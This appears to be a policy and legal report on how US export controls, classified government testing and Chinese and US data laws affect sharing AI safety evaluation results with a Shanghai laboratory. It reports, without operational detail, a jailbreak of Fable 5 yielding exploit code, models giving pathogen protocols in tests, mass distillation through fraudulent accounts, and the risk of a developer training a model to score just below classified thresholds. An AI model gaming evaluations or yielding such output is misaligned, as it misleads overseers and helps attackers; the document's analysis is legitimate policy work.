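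Under the EAR, Americans can often send biological technology without a license to members of the Australia Group, 43 governments that cooperate to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. China is not a member, so Americans will usually need a license to send it technology for producing a listed pathogen.

License exceptions are unlikely to help. License Exception GOV, for example, covers technology for foreign governments and international organizations working with the US or an allied government on biodefense or on preventing weapons proliferation. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai would be unlikely to qualify. The evaluator could apply for an individual license, which can take a month or more. BIS can also authorize repeated transfers to named people over several years, so a long exchange might not need a new application for every file.

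Approval under the ITAR is almost out of the question. FindLaw's January 2025 text of the rule lists China among the countries subject to a "policy of denial", along with Iran, North Korea and others. Nearly all ITAR exemptions are unavailable for these countries. Even a proposal to transfer military technology needs approval if it is detailed enough for the recipient to decide whether to acquire the technology.

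The same rule requires anyone who knows or has reason to know of a proposed or actual transfer to inform the State Department immediately. If a researcher suggested sending a Chinese laboratory a transcript about militarized anthrax, colleagues who heard the suggestion might have to report it, even if no one sent the file.

### The ban on assisting weapons programs

The EAR restricts what people do as well as the information itself. Under the eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, a US person may not support the development or production of chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world without a license. Similar bans cover missiles and nuclear explosives in many countries, as well as support for Chinese military intelligence.

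"Support" includes any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the weapons program. The rule was narrower in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which prohibited services that the person knew "will directly assist" a chemical or biological weapons program. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons* dates the expansion to March 2021.

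"US person" here covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American organizations, and everyone physically in the United States. A Chinese researcher visiting California is therefore a US person when she gives advice that might help a weapons program, even though she is a foreign person when an American shows her a controlled transcript.

Relying on public facts is not a safe defense, because the section excludes published information and fundamental research from its restrictions on advanced chip-making but not from its weapons bans. No license exception applies to support for biological weapons, and BIS will refuse a license if the support would make a material contribution to them. License applications for support to Chinese military intelligence face a presumption of denial.

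Whether an ordinary exchange needs a license depends largely on what the evaluator knows. Discussing refusal rates with a university laboratory does not become illegal just because the university also does some military research. But the evaluator would need a license to advise the laboratory if it knew the laboratory would pass the advice to a military-intelligence body.

The ban also creates doubt about whether safety testing could itself break the law. Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an American safety researcher who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen for use as a weapon, and they ask whether the researcher has "assisted" in designing a weapon. They think the answer should be no, since testing a model is very different from building a weapon, but they want BIS to say so explicitly so that researchers need not worry about prison.

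### Nuclear information

Two further sets of rules apply to tests of whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as information about designing nuclear weapons, producing the nuclear material for them or using such material to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. The government treats this information as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without seeing a secret document. An evaluator can't get an export license to send it to a colleague in Shanghai.

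The Energy Department's rules on assistance to foreign nuclear programs, known as Part 810, also cover unclassified help. BIS describes them as controls on technology "related to the production of special nuclear materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The department does not give general permission for such help to China, so an American would need specific approval to provide it.

A score on nuclear questions, without the transcripts, should normally fall outside both sets of rules, although the government could still classify a score from its own secret tests. Transcripts are much harder to handle because a tester without a security clearance may be unable to tell which of a model's answers contain Restricted Data, and asking a foreign colleague to check could itself be a violation.

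### One biology report in three versions

Suppose a researcher at the Californian evaluator wants to share its biology report with a colleague at the laboratory in Shanghai, which is not on the Entity List. The shortest version contains the score of 71% and a breakdown by topic. This version is not technology under the EAR or technical data under the ITAR, so the researcher needs neither an exclusion nor a license to send it. The evaluator's confidentiality agreement with the model's developer might still forbid sharing it.

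A longer version adds the method: ten attempts per task with safeguards off, the prompting technique, and the grading rules. This information describes how to run and measure a model and is probably EAR99 at most, so an unlisted laboratory could receive it without a license. The attached private questions and answer key need more care, because a question may describe a failed experiment in enough detail to reveal part of a protocol, and the key will explain how to fix the experiment. The researcher could send the general scoring rules without the questions or the key.

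In one of the transcripts in the full version, the model gives a protocol for producing a listed virus and corrects the tester's mistakes. That is probably technology required to produce a listed item. The evaluator has not published it and does not intend to, so neither exclusion applies. The researcher would need a license to send it to Shanghai and could not count on a license exception. If the protocol were for an agent modified for military use, the ITAR would apply and the State Department's policy would be to deny a license.

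The researcher could instead delete the protocol and keep the number of exchanges, the points at which the model refused and the grade for each stage. The colleague would learn how much help the model gave but would not receive the protocol.

The rules under the EAR depend on who the recipient is, as the table shows. The table assumes that the method is EAR99 technology and that nobody involved knows of a link to a weapons program.

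| Recipient | Score | Method without questions | Transcript with a protocol for a listed virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted laboratory in Shanghai | No license | No license | License needed |
| BAAI | No license | License needed, with a presumption of denial | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa at the evaluator's office | No license | No license | License needed, as a deemed export |
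| Chinese citizen with US permanent residence at the same office | No license | No license | No license |
| British colleague in London | No license | No license | Usually no license, because Britain belongs to the Australia Group |

### Model output that recombines public facts

The virus protocol would be harder to classify if the model had put it together entirely from public sources. Suppose each step appears in a journal article, but no article gives the whole sequence. The researcher might argue that everything in the protocol was already public. A prosecutor might reply that the sequence is the valuable part and that nobody had published it.

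Just Security takes a view closer to the prosecutor's. It argues that export controls depend on what information can be used for, regardless of whether a person or a model wrote it, and that models can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contains. It also points out that a model's answer goes to one user, so making a chatbot available to the public does not publish every answer it gives.

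That reasoning is persuasive for a new and detailed protocol, but it does not settle how much a model must combine published facts before its output no longer counts as published. A model that puts three textbook facts in an obvious order has added very little. The EAR's definition of published information sets no test for this, and US agencies had issued no authoritative guidance on model outputs when the Just Security article appeared.

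The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested whether publicly available AI models produce technical data controlled under ITAR. Together with an expert who had previously made ITAR classifications for the State Department, it asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military items, without using jailbreaks. Every model produced information that was likely to count as ITAR technical data in at least one category. The institute did not build any of the items to check whether the instructions worked, and it withheld the categories to avoid helping people get around the rules. The result does not show how often models produce such information.

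A transcript full of mistakes might fall outside the definition of technology, since a protocol that cannot work is arguably not "necessary" for producing anything. But an expert would have to mark the mistakes to establish this. The corrections could be more sensitive than the transcript, because a reader could learn from them which steps to trust and how to fix the rest.

US export law could restrict sending a Chinese developer the output of its own open-weight model. If an American ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in California and the model produced a novel protocol for a listed virus, the transcript would be in the United States and could be subject to the EAR. Sending it to Zhipu might then need a license, even though Zhipu could ask its own model the same question. BIS can relax controls on items available from foreign sources, but Just Security notes that BIS does so case by case and that the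 procedure does not suit models that can generate endless new information.

### Whether the rules obstruct testing

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that these rules hinder safety testing even among allies. Many of the best biosecurity experts working with American companies are Canadian, British or European. If a Canadian designs the prompts, a Briton reviews the protocols and a French academic reads the report, one evaluation may involve several exports under two sets of rules. AI companies want to finish testing within weeks, but an authorization can take a month or more. So a company may delay its release, use only American testers, cut back the testing or risk breaking the law.

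Many transfers to Australia Group countries need no license under the EAR. The ITAR are a bigger obstacle because their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents. Bloomfield and colleagues explain how license applications could delay evaluations, but they do not identify a case where this happened.

Bloomfield and colleagues' main evidence from industry is a request by OpenAI. In September 2025, the White House asked in the Federal Register for ideas on regulatory changes that would promote AI innovation and adoption. OpenAI's reply, from its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), is dated October 27. They say it named export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorizations to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without individual licenses. OpenAI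 has a commercial interest in lighter regulation, but it also has direct experience of running these tests.

In August 2026, the EAR's list of excluded information still did not mention AI safety testing. Sharing test results may still be allowed in other ways, since the government can create a license exception or give a company an authorization without announcing it.

Bloomfield and colleagues also give the best argument on the other side, which is that a developer may be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, so it has a legal reason to find out beforehand what the model will reveal. Just Security likewise concludes that the company that runs a closed model is probably the exporter. Civil liability is strict, so the company might still be liable even if it showed that the user had jailbroken the model.

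Export law gives companies a stronger reason to test their models if they expect it to be enforced. It might also discourage some from testing, because a report showing that a model gives out controlled information could be used as evidence against a company that released the model anyway. Clearer rules could reduce that problem by protecting careful testing while still holding developers responsible for what they release.

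Companies can already reduce the risk inside their own offices. Universities and defense contractors use technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled information and how the organization logs access. Just Security recommends these plans for AI developers too, whose internal models may be more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. A company with such a plan could let a Chinese employee work on refusal rates while keeping the virus transcripts from them.

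Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to publish guidance, speed up licensing and create narrow exceptions for approved evaluators. The exceptions might require personnel screening, records for government review and regular audits. They might also cover only foreigners from "specified low-risk jurisdictions", which would almost certainly exclude China. The evaluator in California could then show its virus transcripts to a British expert more easily, but would still need a license to send them to Shanghai.

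## Access to models and secrecy in US government testing

Suppose the Californian evaluator sends the laboratory in Shanghai its headline cyber score of 62%, which export law allows. The laboratory would want to repeat some of the tests before relying on the score, so it would need access to the model. It would also need details such as the tasks and the score that counts as dangerous. Both are hard to get. Leading American developers do not let organizations in China use their strongest models, and for 18 days in June 2026 the US government required a license to let any foreigner use two of them. The same month, President Trump ordered a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

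### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was available to the public. Mythos 5, which had fewer, was available only to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government uses such letters to tell a single company that it needs a license for certain exports.

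The order required Anthropic to have a license to provide either version to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company shut off both versions for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

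The two sides disagreed about how serious this was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had given the company only verbal evidence, and the flaws shown in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known.

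Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the letter denied Chinese users a capability that a Chinese company already offered. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is an EAR rule that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

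The second ground fits the letter badly because the rule covers a short list of countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it calls a worldwide license requirement on that ground unprecedented.

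BIS had sent is-informed letters before, mostly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that those letters concerned particular customers and often came before a public rule. An evaluator could plan around such a requirement, but not around one that named no customer and covered most of the world's population.

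### The partial exemption, the withdrawal and the lawsuit

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The letter changed nothing for Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, for a group the government had approved. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that OpenAI agreed the same day, at the administration's request, to release GPT-5.6 first to government-approved partners.

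On June 30, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either version, and public access returned the next day. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes his statement in the letter that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

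Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and its misuse reports before publication. The government now receives some of the most sensitive parts of an evaluation result early and by agreement, which may add to the Chinese government's suspicion of American developers.

The table shows who needed a license at each stage. It assumes that the Shanghai laboratory is not on the Entity List.

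| Who wanted to use the model | Under the June 12 letter | Mythos 5 after June 26 | Either version after June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa at Anthropic | License needed | Exempt | No license |
| Foreign employee of an approved partner | License needed | Exempt | No license |
| British government tester | License needed | License needed, unless approved as a partner | No license |
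| Laboratory in Shanghai | License needed | License needed | No license, but Anthropic's own terms exclude it |

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the first letter. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute and that the models are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from some controls. The letter's withdrawal a week later may have left the court with nothing to decide, so the case may not settle whether the letter was lawful.

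The settlement also set no rule for future cases. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) objects that the two sides reached it through private letters, without publishing what had justified the restriction or what had satisfied the government. The think tank warns that companies may become less open about weaknesses in their models if disclosure leads to a recall. Testers have the same reason to hesitate, since the public lost access to the model for over two weeks after the Amazon researchers reported one jailbreak.

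### Why treating remote use as an export was new

When someone uses a closed model over the internet, they receive its answers, but its weights stay on the developer's servers. Rozenshtein separates three things that an export control might cover: the weights, dangerous answers, and any use of the model.

The weights are the easiest part to classify as controlled technology, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Controlling them would affect few people outside the company, though it could shut out foreign employees who work on the model directly. Some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology, but the letter required a license for the models themselves and did not single out any kind of answer. It also treated letting a foreigner use the models as a release.

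BIS had taken a different view of remote use for years. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither technology nor source code. Mayer Brown notes that industry has relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the letter went out. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

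Commerce's best reply is probably distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. A user who can copy much of a model's ability this way may not need the weights. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to source code, but BIS still does not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should matter more.

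That comparison fits the text of the rules well, but it fits the facts less well if distilling a model is much easier than reconstructing source code. The difference could be a reason to change the law, and the House passed a bill to do so in January 2026. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS the power to regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have that power.

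Lutnick's second and third letters did not withdraw the claim that remote use can be an export. He ended the license requirement on June 30, writing that a license was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### What that reading would mean for a Chinese evaluator

An unlisted laboratory in Shanghai would mainly face uncertainty. Most models would probably need no license, but BIS could impose a license requirement on any of them by letter, with immediate effect. A laboratory could lose access to a model after finishing only 1,500 of 4,000 planned runs. It might never get the same version back, because the developer may change the safeguards in the meantime, as Anthropic did in June.

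BAAI and Zhipu would be in a much worse position because they are on the Entity List. If letting someone use a model counts as exporting it, an American developer would probably need a license to let either organization use any closed model, even if BIS never sent a letter about that model. Under the older view, the Entity List would not prevent BAAI from testing an American model online, as long as the answers contained no controlled technology.

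The reading would also affect people working in the United States. Under the letter, a Chinese citizen on a work visa at the Californian evaluator would have needed a license to run any test on Fable 5, as would a British colleague. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, would have needed one to continue. Asking a trusted third country to repeat the test for both sides would therefore not have avoided the license requirement.

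The letter did not restrict information about the models, so the evaluator could still have sent a score to Shanghai, but the laboratory could not lawfully check it without a license.

### Developers' own bars on Chinese users

Even with no license requirement, the Shanghai laboratory could not simply open an account. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking requests from there to its API, which lets other software use its models. Anthropic does not serve China either.

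In September 2025, Anthropic tightened its terms to exclude any organization more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region such as China, wherever the organization operates. An Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore is therefore excluded. A Chinese citizen who works for an American nonprofit can still use the models, because the rule depends on who owns the organization. In that respect, Anthropic's rule is narrower than the government's letter was.

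These restrictions are contract terms, so a developer could make an exception for a Chinese evaluator without asking the government, provided export law allowed it. The developer might let the evaluator run an agreed set of tests under supervision. But it would have to trust the evaluator not to misuse the model's answers, and distillation has made that harder.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. Later that year, Anthropic named distillation as one of its reasons for the ownership rule. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Those figures come from Anthropic's own investigation, and outsiders would struggle to check them because the evidence is in Anthropic's user records and the accused developers'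 training data.

An honest evaluation can look like distillation, because both involve sending a model thousands of carefully varied requests and saving the answers. A developer watching the traffic may not be able to tell them apart, and the purpose can change afterward. For example, if the Shanghai laboratory kept 4,000 full transcripts and later passed them to a Chinese developer, that developer could train on them. Returning only grades to the laboratory would reduce the risk, but then the laboratory could not check the grading.

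The accusations also affect what governments are willing to discuss. Asia Society expects AI and hacking to be an especially sensitive subject in talks, citing distillation and Chinese cyber operations against American infrastructure. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries".

### The executive order and its classified benchmark

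Trump's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up two things. The NSA is the Pentagon agency responsible for electronic intelligence and protecting secret government networks.

The first is a classified benchmarking process that measures how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". CAISI has little formal role under the order, and its parent, NIST, is only one of several bodies the lead agencies must consult.

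The second is a voluntary framework for testing models before release. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day review, and that Trump dropped it after Sacks urged him to reconsider.

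The order does not authorize a mandatory license for releasing a model. Ten days later, Lutnick used export law to impose a license requirement on a model Anthropic had already released. A developer deciding whether to volunteer for testing now has to consider what the government might do with a bad result.

The order does not define a covered model, which IAPS, an AI policy think tank, considers one of the main questions left open. No later document has publicly answered it. The administration finalized the framework in August but had not released the text by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the White House cyber office then refused to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration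 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Whether CAISI's pause has ended

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The instruction came amid concern that people might use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing for the government.

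Security was probably not the only motive. According to the Journal's sources, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The newspaper described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

CAISI published again in July, but both reports, on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, were about Chinese models. The reports also became less open about American models. The GLM-5.2 report names Anthropic's Mythos Preview and gives its score. According to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), the joint report with Britain two weeks later gave Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2% and the top American models an average of 76.2%, but did not name those models.

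ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reports that the center no longer publishes its research and has no permanent leader. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to the White House, which did not answer specific questions about the center. The pause in publication therefore appears to have continued, apart from a brief exception in July for Chinese models.

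Developers can still disclose CAISI's findings on American models. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it announced that CAISI's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic chose which finding to relay, and its announcement gives no CAISI score, method or number of attempts, so a Chinese evaluator could make almost no use of the finding.

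### What classification does to a score

Classification makes it illegal for officials to share test results at their own discretion. If CAISI runs an unclassified test and a model scores 62%, officials can publish the score, send it to another government or keep it to themselves. But an official commits a crime by passing the same score to Shanghai without authorization if the NSA obtained it from its classified benchmark and classified it, and an export license would not change that. The government could declassify the score, but a senior official would have to decide that helping a Chinese laboratory was worthwhile.

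Thresholds lose even more of their value when they are classified. A developer or laboratory anywhere can measure its own model against a published threshold and know when to add safeguards. If the threshold is classified, it has to ask the NSA whether its model has crossed it. An American developer can ask under the voluntary framework, but a Chinese developer has no equivalent route.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A cyber benchmark written by the NSA may draw on attack methods that the agency uses or is trying to defend against. Asia Society notes that publishing the thresholds could also reveal sensitive information about cyber operations. A rival might use the thresholds to work out which abilities worry American officials most, and a developer could train a model to score just below them.

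An overall score, such as 62%, reveals little to a reader who does not know the questions, but a detailed breakdown by type of attack could show where American defenses are weak. The government could keep the questions and the breakdown secret and still publish overall scores, as CAISI did with its own private benchmarks.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He supports the NSA's involvement and wants it to work with CAISI. He argues that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's reports warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. The second argument is a reason to publish results about Chinese models but not American ones, so it might restore publication without helping an exchange much.

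The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also says that developers can decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It warns that gathering sensitive details about many models in government systems would make those systems an attractive target for hackers. Asia Society adds that many in the industry dislike classified evaluation, and that a process focused on hacking risks may miss biological misuse or models that act on their own.

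Officials could release some safeguards developed through classified testing without releasing the tests themselves. Since April 2024, the US nuclear weapons agency and national laboratories have tested in a Top Secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society, the agency and laboratories also worked with Anthropic on classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear requests, and the method is reaching other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

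A warning based on a classified test would be harder for a foreign recipient to use. If an American official told Chinese officials that a Chinese model had crossed the NSA's threshold, they could not see the threshold or repeat the test, and would have to decide whether to trust a rival government's intelligence agency. The American official could make the warning more credible by pointing to a similar result on a public benchmark, if there was one.

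Classification generally applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so the Californian evaluator's own cyber score does not become secret just because the NSA runs a similar test. The evaluator could still send the score to Shanghai. However, any staff who also worked on the classified benchmark would have to keep what they learned there out of the evaluator's public tests, so a cautious manager would probably assign the classified and public work to separate teams.

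## Data-transfer rules in China and the United States

The laboratory in Shanghai would learn little from the Californian evaluator's cyber score of 62% without some of the transcripts behind it. Those transcripts can contain personal information, which both countries restrict sending to the other. Under Chinese law, the restrictions depend mainly on what the files contain and how many people they describe. Under the main US rule, they also depend on whether the transfer is part of a commercial deal.

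How much a transcript reveals about people depends largely on who wrote the prompts. When testers write them, the transcript may contain information only about the testers, whose account names appear in the log. But testers may also want conversations between a model and its ordinary users, because these show what people ask for and how they misuse the answers. Such conversations can include names, workplaces and medical histories.

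### China's data laws

The Data Security Law, the broadest of the Chinese laws, has been in force since September 2021. It defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form" (*Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, English translation by DigiChina, 2021), which includes every part of an evaluation result, even a headline score. However, its export rules mainly concern important data, meaning data whose leak or misuse could harm national security, the economy or the public.

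China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021 and covers information about identifiable people. The law treats some of this information as sensitive, including details of health, finances, religious belief and movements, and anything about a child under 14. Anyone sending personal information abroad must tell the people concerned who will receive it and assess how the transfer could affect them. If the sender relies on their consent, it must also get separate consent for the transfer. Agreeing to a chatbot's general terms probably does not count as separate consent.

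The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, offers three procedures for sending data abroad. In a security assessment, the CAC reviews the planned export. Under a standard contract, the sender and the foreign recipient sign terms written by the CAC. For certification, an approved body checks how the parties handle personal information.

The *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), set out which procedure, if any, a sender must follow to transfer data abroad. They took effect on March 22, 2024, and override the CAC's earlier export rules where the two conflict. The Network Data Security Regulations, in force since January 2025, repeat the Provisions' central points about important data. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued these regulations, so the CAC cannot undo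 them on its own.

### When an export from China needs approval

The Shanghai laboratory could work through the provisions in this order:

1. Look for important data. If the file contains any, the laboratory needs a security assessment, however small the file is.
2. Look for personal information. If the file contains neither personal information nor important data, the laboratory can send it without any of the three procedures. The provisions specifically mention academic cooperation here.
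3. Look for a special exemption. Personal information is exempt if it came from abroad and the laboratory only processed it, or if someone's life, health or property is in danger and the export is necessary to protect them. A laboratory in a free-trade zone may also send anything that is not on the zone's list of restricted data. Other exemptions cover staff records and contracts such as hotel bookings.
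4. Check whether the sender operates critical information infrastructure, such as a telecoms network. If it does, it needs a security assessment to export any personal information that is not exempt.
5. Count the people. Any other sender adds up everyone whose information it has exported since January 1 and applies the thresholds below.

| People since January 1 | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information |
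|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | Exempt | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | Exempt | Security assessment |
| 100,000 to 999,999 | Standard contract or certification | Security assessment |
| 1 million or more | Security assessment | Security assessment |

No amount of sensitive information is small enough to be exempt. A sender needs a standard contract or certification to transfer even a single conversation in which a user describes a mental illness, but needs neither to transfer 90,000 users' questions about cooking. In both cases, the sender must inform users and protect the data.

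The count covers the sender's exports for the whole year, so a large Chinese developer that already sends customer data abroad could need an assessment before sending a few hundred test transcripts. An approved assessment lasts three years, and the sender can apply to extend it for another three. Two laboratories planning a long series of exchanges might therefore need only one assessment, provided they kept to what the CAC had approved.

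These procedures would still apply if the files stayed on a server in Shanghai but the Californian evaluator could open them over the internet, because the CAC also regards remote access from abroad as an export.

### How data becomes important data

Each region and government department draws up a catalogue of important data in its own field, and national officials coordinate the work. There is no single public list. An organization must identify and report the important data it holds. But if no department or region has told it that its data is important, or announced this publicly, it does not have to apply for an assessment on that ground.

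That rule considerably helps the Shanghai laboratory, which would otherwise have to guess whether 1,500 test transcripts could harm national security. It gives an American partner less certainty. A department can notify the laboratory privately, so the partner cannot confirm from public lists alone that a file is safe to receive. The department could also send its notice halfway through an exchange.

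Neither the Data Security Law nor the March 2024 provisions mention AI test data. Legal60's *China Releases New Regulation On Cross-Border Data Transfers* describes a recommended but not mandatory national standard for classifying data, in effect since October 2024. The standard's criteria for important data include information that could help someone attack critical infrastructure. A transcript of a model breaking into a copy of a real power company's network might meet that criterion, but one of a model refusing to write a phishing email almost certainly would not.

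Free-trade zones can set more specific rules. The list that Beijing's zone issued in 2024 has a section on AI training data. Test transcripts are not training data when testers write them, but a developer could later train on them, so a laboratory in that zone would be wise to ask the local regulator before relying on the exemption.

If a laboratory exports important data without an assessment, the authorities can fine it at least 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), fine the responsible managers, and suspend its business. They can also review any data activity that may affect national security, and the result is final. An export that needs no CAC procedure could still face such a review. Separate rules apply to state secrets and undisclosed software flaws.

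### Requests from foreign courts and law enforcement

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars organizations and individuals in China from giving any data stored in mainland China, even a harmless evaluation score, to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. The authorities handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of "equality and reciprocity". Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a legal guide, discusses the article under blocking statutes, which are laws that limit compliance with foreign legal demands.

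Sending a score to the FBI would require approval under Article 36, but sending it to a nonprofit in California should not, because the nonprofit is neither a court nor a law enforcement body. CAISI is harder to classify because it is a testing body but belongs to the same department as BIS, which enforces export controls. A cautious Chinese lawyer would probably want approval before a score was sent to CAISI, particularly if CAISI were free to pass it to BIS.

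Jones Day's *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), a law firm's early reading, suggested that the article might also restrict giving data to foreign parties collecting evidence for civil disputes. If so, the Shanghai laboratory would need approval to send its transcripts to a lawyer suing an AI developer in California.

If a US agency subpoenaed transcripts that the Californian evaluator had already received from Shanghai, Article 36 would probably not prevent the evaluator from handing them over, since the evaluator is not a Chinese organization and its copies are outside mainland China. But if the laboratory had known that the agency wanted the files, Chinese officials might well see the original transfer as a way around the law. The laboratory could ask the evaluator to promise to warn it of any subpoena, but that promise would not override a US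 court order.

Article 36 could also delay an urgent warning. If the laboratory discovered from its logs that criminals were using a model to attack an American hospital, it could warn the hospital directly, and the emergency exemption might cover the names of staff whose passwords the criminals had stolen. But it would need approval from the Chinese authorities before sending the same logs to the FBI, because Article 36 has no emergency exception.

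Fines for breaking Article 36 start at 100,000 yuan for an organization and can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases. The authorities can also fine the individuals responsible up to 500,000 yuan, so a researcher has a personal reason to be careful about answering an email from an American official. The Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar ban for personal information.

### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

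The closest American equivalent to China's export procedures is a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, which took effect in April 2025. It is meant to stop China and other adversaries from getting Americans' personal data through commercial deals, since they could use the data for espionage or to develop AI and military capabilities. The department's *Data Security* page describes the program as "effectively export controls".

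The rule covers six kinds of sensitive personal data once an American sender reaches a bulk threshold with the same recipient within 12 months. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, the text of the rule, gives these thresholds:

| Kind of data | Bulk threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genetic sequences | 100 Americans |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 Americans |
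| Biometric identifiers, such as voice prints | 1,000 Americans |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 Americans |
| Finances | 10,000 Americans |
| Linked personal identifiers | 100,000 Americans |
| A mixture of these | The lowest threshold that applies to anything in the mixture |

Chat logs can easily contain linked identifiers, such as a name with an email address and an IP address. A name with only an email address does not count.

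The rule sets no minimum quantity for some data about government workers. If an evaluator marketed a set of transcripts containing sensitive personal data as coming from federal employees, the rule could apply to even a single transcript.

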